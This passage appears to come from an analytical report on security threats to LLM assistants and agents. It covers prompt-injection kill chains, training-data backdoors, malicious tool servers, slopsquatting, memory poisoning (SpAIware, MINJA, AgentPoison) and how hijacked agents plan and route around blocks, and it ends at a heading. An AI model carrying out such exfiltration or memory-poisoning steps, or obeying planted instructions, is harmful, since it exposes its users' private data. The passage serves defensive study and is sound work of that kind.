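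A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking, because the list ranks ten risks against one another. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened its definition to include programs that automatically load images and links from a model's answer. EchoLeak extracted data through this kind of program.

The 2026 edition was the first to use incident records as well as expert opinion. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to read and sort them. Of these, 6,639 contained enough detail to sort. A vote by practitioners made up three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data made up the rest. The project's leaders said they didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They gave the data enough weight to move an entry when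 it differed widely from the vote, but not enough to rewrite the list.

Excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure ranked most similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident data. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It rose only two places, as one would expect from the weights. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

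OWASP attributes this to the effort teams put into defending against injection, which leaves fewer successful attacks to report. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used injection or victims seldom noticed it. Classification may also affect the count. EchoLeak's public record mentions both injection and disclosure, so a classifier limited to one category could reasonably have chosen either. Vulnerability databases also mostly record product flaws, and each flaw gets one entry regardless of how many people it harmed. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what security professionals worry about, but much weaker evidence of how often users are harmed.

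### The seven stages of promptware

Security analysts often describe a conventional intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages in which defenders can interrupt the attacker at several points. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to attacks that work through prompts:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker gets instructions into the context window by prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak overcomes the model's refusal to do what the instructions ask.
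3. **Reconnaissance.** The instructions make the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach. In a conventional intrusion this comes before the break-in.
4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive into later sessions, for example in a stored document or in the assistant's memory.
5. **Command and control.** The compromised system keeps fetching new instructions, so the attacker can change its task.
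6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker steals data, takes money, runs code or operates a device.

An attacker can skip or combine stages, with one exception: command and control must have persistence, because an attacker can't keep directing a system without lasting access to it.

The researchers applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, but they give different totals for attacks that passed through four or more stages. They report at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. The lower figure includes only attacks from 2025 and 2026. Their results table lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five, for a total of 22, which matches a count of the individual cases. No attack went through more than five stages.

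| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily come to cover more of the chain. The averages calculated from their counts support this only modestly, because most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024 and the average hardly changed afterwards. The 2023 figure is also based on just three cases.

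The later stages are also less common than one might expect from the totals. Only one of the 36 cases included reconnaissance, and only two included command and control through prompts alone. Persistence is much more common, partly because the researchers define it broadly. They count a hostile email as persistent if it sits in a mailbox until a search retrieves it, so EchoLeak reaches four stages even though it stored nothing in Copilot's memory.

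The 36 cases were selected for their prominence, and many are demonstrations by researchers, so they show what attackers could do at each date, not what they usually did. In some cases, the attacker used the system directly, so no third party turned it against its user. For example, in November 2024 someone posed as an administrator and persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet.

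Promptware starts with a prompt by definition, so the researchers exclude conventional software exploits, even those that do the same damage. Many of the threats below therefore fall outside their seven stages.

### Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish documents that plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The poisoned documents pair the trigger with the behaviour, and the model learns the connection. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

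Vassilev and colleagues describe one way an attacker can get documents into the training data. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses instead of the text itself. An attacker can buy domains on these lists that have come up for sale and replace their contents before a developer downloads them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing the trigger followed by random gibberish. The researchers repeated every combination three times.

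The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The backdoored models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and wrote coherently otherwise. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

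Gibberish would be only a nuisance to a user, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that a model complied with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present.

None of these tests shows that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant leak its user's mail. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and developers filter their data and train models further after this first stage. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, though how quickly depended on how the researchers had introduced the poison. But these tests do show that developers can't rely on a large quantity of clean text to keep a small amount of poison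 from working.

Many companies build products on models that someone else has trained and published, so an attacker can publish one with a backdoor already in it, without depending on which documents a developer collects. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the next developer and additional safety training. The supply chain also includes smaller parts. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, mentions adapters, which are add-on files that adjust a model for a particular job. Users of the finished product usually can't tell where the model or these parts came from.

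### Malicious tool servers and extensions

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol. If the travel assistant sends its mail through such a server, the server receives every message in full as part of the assistant's normal work. A dishonest operator can therefore read the messages without tricking the model.

Berenstein describes a server that impersonated Postmark, an email delivery service. It sent the agent's messages as requested, so everything appeared to work for the user, but it secretly copied each message to the attacker. The attack used no hidden instructions, so training a model to ignore them would not have stopped it.

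Other add-ons do attack through the model. Brodt and colleagues list 36 incidents, only two of which started with an add-on of this kind. In April 2025, a malicious tool server stole users' conversations. In January 2026, a "skill" file, a document that tells an assistant how to do a particular kind of task, got Anthropic's Claude Cowork to give away the user's files. A skill file is supposed to contain instructions, so a user who installs one has told the assistant to obey it. The count of two is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because the list covers only promptware and would leave out a server that merely copies mail.

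Browser extensions can cause similar trouble, as the forged click that set off Claude for Chrome showed.

Agents make these attacks harder to prevent because they often choose components while they work, whereas a conventional program's developer picks its libraries in advance and can inspect them. Berenstein gives the example of a finance agent that looks up a tool and calls a hostile one because its name resembles the right tool's. OWASP's agentic category also covers components that are unsafe without being hostile. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the GitHub connector, which had all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself, a flaw that checking the supplier's honesty would not have caught.

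### Insecure generated code

Models that write code learn from published code, including its mistakes, so they can produce a program that does what the user asked but also lets an intruder in. The user may be unable to spot the flaw, particularly if they asked for the program because they can't write one. An attacker doesn't have to be involved when the code is written and only has to find the weakness later.

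An attacker can also cause the flaw deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoned training data can lead a code-suggestion model to recommend insecure code. It is quicker to influence the assistant while it works. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that text in a GitHub issue, a public report of a software problem, could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor to a project. According to Brodt and colleagues, the change could pass a human reviewer. If it did, the victims would include everyone who later installed the software, whether or not they used AI.

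Coding assistants account for seven of the 21 cases from 2025 and 2026 in the review, more than any other type of system. They attract attention because they can run code and often have access to passwords and keys. Some also run what they write without waiting for approval, so a user may not see a bad command until it has taken effect.

### Invented package names

Programmers usually install some packages, ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model for code, note the names it invents, and register malicious packages under them. A programmer who later gets the same suggestion and follows it will install the attacker's software. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings.

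Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

A 2024 study of 16 models found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open-source models did not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He checked each package name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's date with the answer's date, so that names registered after the answer still counted as invented.

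The rates ran from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best commercial model of 2024 had scored 3.59%, so the newer commercial models did not improve on it. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in the test with downloadable weights, did about as well as the others. 104 names were invented by all five models, so a malicious package using one of them could reach the customers of several AI companies.

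Churilov's earlier versions reported higher rates and 127 shared names. He lowered these figures after finding that some of the "invented" names were correct. In Python, the name a program uses for a package can differ from its name in the registry, and he had counted the names used in programs as registry names.

The same difficulty affects *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that people run on their own computers. In the study, a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented. Half of the 179 did not exist on PyPI. The rest existed but had suspicious details. One of these was "skimage", the name programmers use in code to import the genuine package scikit-image. A model is right to use "skimage" in a program, but if it tells users to install "skimage", they will get whatever someone has registered under that name.

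Churilov was able to test whether attackers act on such lists because one of his own had accidentally been public for six months. In that time, people had registered real packages under about 1% of the invented names, and the rate was the same for names on the public list and names he had never published. His data rule out the possibility that publication raised the rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, but it could have caused a smaller increase. Most of the names thus remain unregistered, at least for now. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and someone registered another suggested name with malware after he had collected the models' answers.

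These figures measure only what models recommend, not how many people install the packages. Many programmers would notice that a package has no documentation and was uploaded last week, but an agent that installs packages itself may not check.

### Leaked conversations

People tell assistants about their health, their employers and their legal problems, and they paste in documents they would not send to a stranger. A conversation can reach outsiders even if nobody has hijacked the assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure usually happens when users accidentally enter personal data, financial details or passwords, and the system later reveals them to other users.

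This can happen through training. Models memorise parts of their training data, so if a provider trains on conversations, a later user may be able to extract what an earlier user wrote. The leaked material may also come from the context window. Vassilev and colleagues report that people can sometimes obtain private information just by asking a model to repeat it, and that some models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%. However, the answers were unreliable and could attribute an address to the wrong person.

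Stored documents create a further risk when several customers share a system. Many products find relevant passages by converting text into lists of numbers called embeddings and searching those. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If a provider does not keep customers' embeddings properly separated, one customer may be able to infer what is in another's documents. According to SC Media, this can happen even when login checks work correctly.

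Sensitive information disclosure ranks near the top of OWASP's list in both the practitioners' vote and the incident record. The category also includes company secrets, credentials and data stolen by injection, so its rank doesn't show how often private conversations leak. The malicious tool server of April 2025 stole conversations specifically, and connecting a tool was enough to expose its victims, even if they had typed nothing unwise into a public chatbot.

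## How does an agent's ability to plan help an attacker?

In the EchoLeak attack, the model only had to find some sensitive text and write it into a web address. Agents can now do much longer jobs because they can plan. They break a goal into steps, choose actions for each step and revise the steps as results come in. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use this ability too.

### The planning loop

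Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, treat the LLM as the agent's planner. It divides a goal into subtasks, reasons through them, and refers back to earlier actions and results when it chooses the next one. The travel assistant might handle the Lisbon request like this:

1. The model takes the goal: a room near the conference, on the right dates, for at most 150 euros a night.
2. It splits the goal into subtasks, such as finding the dates, comparing hotels and paying.
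3. It chooses a subtask and calls a tool for it, perhaps the browser.
4. It reads the result and learns that the nearest hotel is full.
5. It revises the plan to include hotels one metro stop further out, and goes back to step 3.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built a synthetic application that they ran with two models. They prompted the older model to alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the result. The newer model, GPT-4, worked well with just a description of the tools and direct instructions.

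The fifth step creates the security problem. An agent is useful because what it reads changes what it does next. If a page shows "no rooms left", the agent should change its plan. An attacker can therefore write something that looks like an ordinary result but leads the agent to add a harmful step. Narajala and Narayan argue that attackers may influence how an agent divides up a goal or chooses between actions, and that small changes in what it reads can lead to very different outcomes. Their argument is mostly theoretical, based on published research and a panel of seven reviewers, and they did not test the threats extensively on live systems.

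One bad step may also affect later steps, because the model's own output goes back into its context window. Greshake and colleagues saw a possible example when Bing Chat, influenced by injected text, wrongly summarised an article that it summarised correctly at other times. They could not tell whether the injected text alone had caused the error or whether the chatbot's earlier false statements had also contributed.

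### Supplying the goal without the method

The author of ordinary malware has to write out its steps in advance. Greshake and colleagues claimed that an attacker who uses an LLM might only need to define the goal, which the model could then pursue by starting conversations, imitating persuasion techniques and running searches.

Their main evidence is the session in which Bing Chat questioned a supposed journalist to learn his real name. The injected text told the chatbot to persuade him without making him suspicious, but did not specify techniques or topics. The chatbot used his replies to build its pretext. When he asked about the link to the "exclusive" community, it said he could meet other journalists and activists there.

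The attacker could not have written this conversation in advance, because the pretext depended on what the user had just said. A human con artist works similarly, but can't talk to thousands of people at once.

However, this was a single session that the researchers chose as an illustration, and one of them played along as the journalist. The attack also provided the link as a way to send the name out, so the model didn't devise the whole theft. The model's own part, asking a few well-chosen questions, took only modest planning.

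In other tests, the chatbot ran extra searches for evidence to support a planted falsehood, but the researchers noted that the user's follow-up questions might have prompted those searches. They expected models designed for planning to act more independently, and left the study of autonomous agents to future work. In 2023, the claim about goals was therefore a reasonable extrapolation from tests of a chatbot, and better evidence came two years later from an attack with real victims.

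### Less need to know the victim's set-up

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build and manage large software projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on the npm registry, where it had 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). Installing one of these versions immediately ran a script. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the script checked whether the computer had a coding assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and if so, gave the assistant a prompt and left much of the searching to it.

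The assistants' job was to list sensitive files. The malware then copied passwords, keys and other private data to public pages on GitHub, according to Snyk's *weaponizing ai coding agents for malware in the nx malicious package*. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Target Popular Nx Build System in First AI-Weaponized Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of credentials.

Programmers organize their computers differently, and the attackers had never seen these computers. A conventional script can search for passwords only in places its author thought of beforehand. A coding assistant can look through the folders it finds and judge which files seem valuable, so attackers can use a single request on thousands of different computers.

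The case is limited evidence about hijacked agents because malware already running on the computer started the assistants. In an indirect prompt injection, they would instead have come across hostile text while working for their users. The malware could also have stolen files without any AI, and its script searched on its own as well, so the number of stolen credentials doesn't show how much the assistants contributed. But the case shows that criminals thought an assistant's judgement was worth using in a real attack, and that they didn't need to supply an assistant because many victims had already installed one.

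### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Many safeguards check one action at a time. The travel assistant is allowed to search the mailbox and open web pages. Neither action is suspicious by itself, but together they can send private mail to a stranger. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such combinations "unsafe action chains" in *From Thinker to Society*. Narajala and Narayan warn that an attacker could manipulate an agent into combining apparently safe actions to gain more power than any one of them would give. The lethal trifecta is one set of abilities that makes such a combination possible.

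Blocking the whole sequence would often block legitimate tasks too. To book the hotel, the assistant has to find the conference dates in an email and enter them on a hotel's website, which gives an outsider information from private mail. A safeguard would have to depend on what the user wanted to share, which here includes the dates but not, say, a medical letter from the same mailbox.

Researchers have demonstrated harmful sequences on real products. EchoLeak combined Copilot's search of company documents with automatic image loading. In the calendar-invitation attack on Gemini, reading the day's appointments led the model to open a window. In both cases, the researchers worked out the sequence and the model followed it. These attacks are good evidence that permitted actions can add up to serious harm, but they don't show that a model given only a goal would find the right combination. A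 better planner should be more likely to find one, because its developers want it to combine tools to reach goals.

### Searching from inside

An attacker who hijacks an agent often doesn't have to get past a login to reach the user's private files. Stav Cohen of the security firm Zenity, quoted by Notebookcheck, compares an AI browser to an employee who is already logged in to the user's email, files, calendar and work applications. The agent can search these, read what it finds and use that to decide where to look next.

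The Claude for Chrome flaw reported in July 2026 shows how much access an attacker can gain. Constantin explains that a forged click from another extension started one of nine built-in tasks, and Claude then read material using the user's own access. Manifold Security rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, because Claude would then read the material silently. But the attacker could only choose from a fixed list of tasks, so the case is stronger evidence about the agent's access than about its ability to pursue an attacker's goal.

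An earlier flaw in the same product gave attackers more freedom. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, any other plug-in could take over the victim's AI. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) adds that a plug-in with minimal permissions could insert its own prompts. Researchers found that attackers could extract files, emails and code, change what the user saw in the assistant's interface, and erase evidence of the attack.

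Agents can also weaken a protection that people rely on without knowing it. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which generally stops one website from reading a user's data on another. For example, it stops a hotel's page from reading the bank statement open in the next tab. But a browser's built-in agent can read the statement, and the hotel's page may be able to influence the agent. In early 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

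Published attacks seem to have made little use of extended searching so far, since reconnaissance is almost absent from Brodt and colleagues' review. Most researchers knew which product they were attacking and what data it held, so they did not need to make the model explore.

### Working round failed steps

When a file is missing or a website refuses a request, a simple script often stops, but a planning agent tries something else. If the travel assistant can't pay on the hotel's own site, it may go to a booking site, which is probably what the user wants. If the same assistant is following an attacker's instructions and can't email the data out, it might look for another way to send it.

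This would matter for defence because vendors usually fix a leak by blocking the route the data took. That stops a script that knows only one route, but may not stop an agent that can look for others.

There is little public evidence that planning has helped in attacks on users. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat could persist after a failed step, though only in conversation. If the user did not give their name when first asked, it could ask again later.

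The closest case involving an agent with tools is a website that Zscaler found in 2026. It had instructions for AI agents to buy a licence to clear an error that the attacker had made up. An agent trying to get some software working could see the payment as another step in the user's task.

Neither case involved a hijacked agent that ran into a safeguard and found its own way past it. This behavior is reasonable to expect from agents that routinely recover from errors, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other ways planning helps an attacker.

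### How far planning ability has grown

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

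In simplified form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, b sets how quickly that chance falls on longer tasks, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

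The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A task that long takes more than one or two tool calls. METR describes a typical long task as repeatedly fixing a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

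The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty matters because the human times for the newer tasks are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

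Multiplying task length by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore exaggerates progress, but most of the growth since March 2025 was in the range where added length does make tasks harder.

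METR tests agents on legitimate work, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It does not hijack the agents or ask them to harm a user, so its figures show how much ability an attacker might exploit but don't measure how much of it a hijacked agent would use.

Finding a password among someone's files is much like METR's tasks, because it has a clear test of success. METR also compares agents with people who are new to a project, and an intruder is similarly unfamiliar with the victim's files. Deciding which of ten thousand emails would be most useful for blackmail is less like METR's tasks. It takes more judgement, and models are weaker at that. In one of METR's recent tests of judgement, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of them good enough to use.

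Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Faisal relays an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate how long a real task their models could complete with 80% reliability. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. An attacker probably can't rely on someone else's travel assistant to do 27 hours' worth of skilled work. But a skilled person would need less than nine minutes to find a bank statement in an open mailbox and forward it.

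### Are better models harder to hijack?

A more capable model might be harder to hijack. It could detect that a request for the user's emails doesn't belong in a hotel review, and ignore the request. If models get better at resisting such attacks as they get better at planning, users may be safer overall.

There is some evidence for this. Most of the models in Zscaler's test did not pay for the licence, and OpenAI's training on the ranking of messages made a small model more resistant to malicious tool results. But that training specifically taught the model to respect the ranking, so the result doesn't show that better planning alone makes a model safer. A model could get better at long tasks and still rely on a web page it shouldn't trust.

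Greater ability can also make a model vulnerable to attacks that would fail on a weaker one. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had to tell Bing Chat to decode their encoded instructions, but they expected that future models might decode such text without being told. They also described a dilemma in using a second model to screen outside text. A simple model may be harder to hijack but miss an encoded attack, while a model capable enough to decode the attack may be hijacked by it.

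Even if an attempted hijack becomes less likely to succeed, a successful one may do more damage. The expected harm from an attempt is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage if it does. The figures below are illustrative.

| Agent | Chance of hijack | Damage if hijacked | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planner with little access | 20% | 1 unit | 0.2 |
| Strong planner with broad access | 2% | 30 units | 0.6 |
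| Strong planner with restricted access | 2% | 5 units | 0.1 |

The strong planner with broad access is a tenth as likely to be hijacked as the weak one, but its expected harm is three times as great because a successful hijack does thirty times the damage. Expected harm rises whenever the damage grows by a larger factor than the chance of hijack falls.

The table covers a single attempt, but an agent on a long job reads more outside text and so may encounter more attacks. If ten hostile pages each had an independent 2% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, which would undo most of the improvement from 20% to 2%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that ignores one attack will probably ignore a close copy, but an attacker can vary the wording.

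Recent work on browser agents gives good reason to think the damage can be large. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the problem to companies adding agents to browsers without properly separating them from the user's accounts. An attacker who exploits such an agent may be able to reach any data or service the browser can, including banks and health portals. Asking the user for permission does not reliably limit the damage. Notebookcheck reports that researchers defeated the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

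However, nobody has measured how much more damage a better planner does. The 30 units in the table are an assumption, and METR's results can't replace it, because an agent that can do tasks 27 times as long doesn't necessarily cause 27 times the loss. The effect of planning also depends on what the attacker wants. Forwarding one known email takes a single step, so better planning adds nothing to the damage, and a model that resists hijacking better is safer. Planning makes more difference when the attacker doesn't know what the user has, or when the theft takes many steps across several accounts.

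Access also limits the damage. An agent that plans well but can read only hotel pages and spend only 150 euros can't empty a bank account, which is why restricted access brings expected harm down to 0.1 in the table. The objection is therefore right about agents whose access stays the same while their resistance improves. But people tend to give a more capable agent more tasks, more accounts and fewer interruptions. A lower chance of hijack doesn't by itself show that those users are safer.

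### Attackers with agents of their own

An attacker can also run his own agent instead of hijacking the victim's. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although only a few of the break-ins succeeded and Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work. Anthropic could study these attacks because they ran on its own service, but it would not see similar attacks that used a model on the attacker's own computers. Making people's own assistants harder to hijack would not prevent such thefts, which can expose the records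 of people who have never used an AI system.

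## How does an agent's memory help an attacker?

Planning helps an attacker within a single task, but memory can carry the attack into later tasks unrelated to the page or email where it began. Persistent memory is information that a system stores in one session and puts back into the context window in later ones. Memory poisoning means causing a system to store false facts or hostile instructions that influence its later behaviour.

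### Where an agent keeps information

The conversation is held in the context window, which Zhang and colleagues call short-term memory. The conversation, including any hostile text, disappears when the session ends unless the system has saved some of it. The table shows how short-term memory differs from three longer-lasting stores, using the travel assistant as the example.

| Store | How the system writes it | How the system reads it back | Where outside text can enter |
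|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | The application adds each message and tool result | The model receives it at every step | A hotel page or email that the assistant opens |
| Saved notes about the user | The user asks for a note, or the model decides to keep something | The application adds the notes to each new session, or the model searches them | A page that makes a false claim about what the user prefers |
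| Document store | The user adds files, and new mail arrives by itself | A search finds passages that resemble the request | An email or a shared file |
| Records of past tasks | The system saves what it did and how it turned out | A search finds earlier tasks that resemble the new one | A page that influenced the earlier task |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write to its long-term memory. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, even if the instruction came from a web page. The developer may have told it to keep anything useful, which leaves the choice to the model. When the context window fills up or a session ends, the agent may save a summary, which can mix a stranger's claims with the user's own words. Some agents also turn a finished task into a saved procedure, or "skill", for similar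 tasks.

Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most serious target because a procedure directly determines what the agent does. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a hostile step can become more firmly established each time the agent runs it.

A mailbox can work as memory too, which is why Brodt and colleagues count a hostile email waiting in an archive as persistent.

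### Early demonstrations, 2023 and 2024

Resetting a model does not remove an attack saved in the system's notes, as Greshake and colleagues showed with a synthetic application. They got the application to save part of an attack in its notes, then reset the model before the next session. The model behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, and reading the note compromised it again. The test was artificial, since the user had to ask for the old conversation.

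OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most types of account that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT used stored memories in new conversations without the user asking. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found that an untrusted website or document could create memories. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* describes how he got ChatGPT to store that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat. He reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report after classifying the problem as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

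In June he sent OpenAI a more damaging version. His blog post, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes how it worked in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers:

1. The user has ChatGPT read an untrusted page or document.
2. Text in it makes ChatGPT save a hostile instruction as a memory.
3. In every later conversation, ChatGPT sends the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker through the web address of an invisible image, the same route that EchoLeak later used.

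OpenAI had known of this leak since April 2023 and had added a check on web addresses that December, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The Mac app, released later, had the same flaw until OpenAI fixed it in September 2024. Rehberger pointed out that the fix stopped the leak, but that a website could still make ChatGPT store whatever the site's author wanted.

The leak in the Mac app has since been closed, but the fix left ChatGPT's memory available to anyone who found another way to leak data. *ZombieAgent*, from the security firm Radware, describes a later attack that again used the memory. The firm put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved the instructions to its memory. From then on, it carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. In the demonstration, that task was to leak sensitive data.

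### Poisoned records of past tasks

An agent that uses its past tasks as examples may copy whatever is wrong with them. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records. The researchers assumed that the attacker could add records to the agent's memory and that the user's later request would contain a particular trigger phrase. The phrase caused the agent's search to return the planted records, which the agent then imitated. For the driving agent, which had about 23,000 past experiences, adding 20 records was enough.

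The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but this corresponds to how often the search returned the planted records. The attack achieved its final effect about 63% of the time. The tests were done in 2024 on models that are now old. The attack's assumptions also rarely fit a private assistant, because a stranger usually can't write directly to its memory, let alone choose the words of its user's requests. The attack is more plausible if an agent draws on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

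*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary customer of a service that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker asks questions that contain misleading claims, and the agent saves its own faulty reasoning as a record of a past task. For example, the agent might record that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent finds the record, repeats the reasoning and may return the wrong prescription.

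On average, the attacker managed to plant 98.2% of the records, and the agent repeated the faulty reasoning on 76.8% of the later test questions. The second figure ranged from 57% for one set of hospital data to 99% for a shopping agent.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The memories started empty or with four records, and in most tests the attacker asked 15 questions for every 50 from other people. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital dataset fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed above 80% on two other datasets. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a January 2026 paper on health record agents also called the conditions idealised.

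MINJA's success rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone whose assistant doesn't share its memory with other users, unless the attacker takes over that person's account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that research on defences has concentrated on AgentPoison and MINJA, even though outsiders can also reach an agent's memory through content its tools retrieve.

### Memory poisoning in 2026

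Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. This took little skill, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Some companies tried to store entire advertisements. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers have left there.

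Microsoft has since added several protections to Copilot, including filtering known injection patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. This is encouraging for Copilot's users, but the buttons also targeted ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

In July 2026 Constantin listed poisoned memory among four ways research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days. In August the security firm Forcepoint described a hypothetical attack that could easily happen to the travel assistant. The assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where a sentence hidden from human visitors names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact, and when the user's flight is cancelled a month later, it recommends the company. TechRadar reports that researchers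 have demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### What memory adds to an attack

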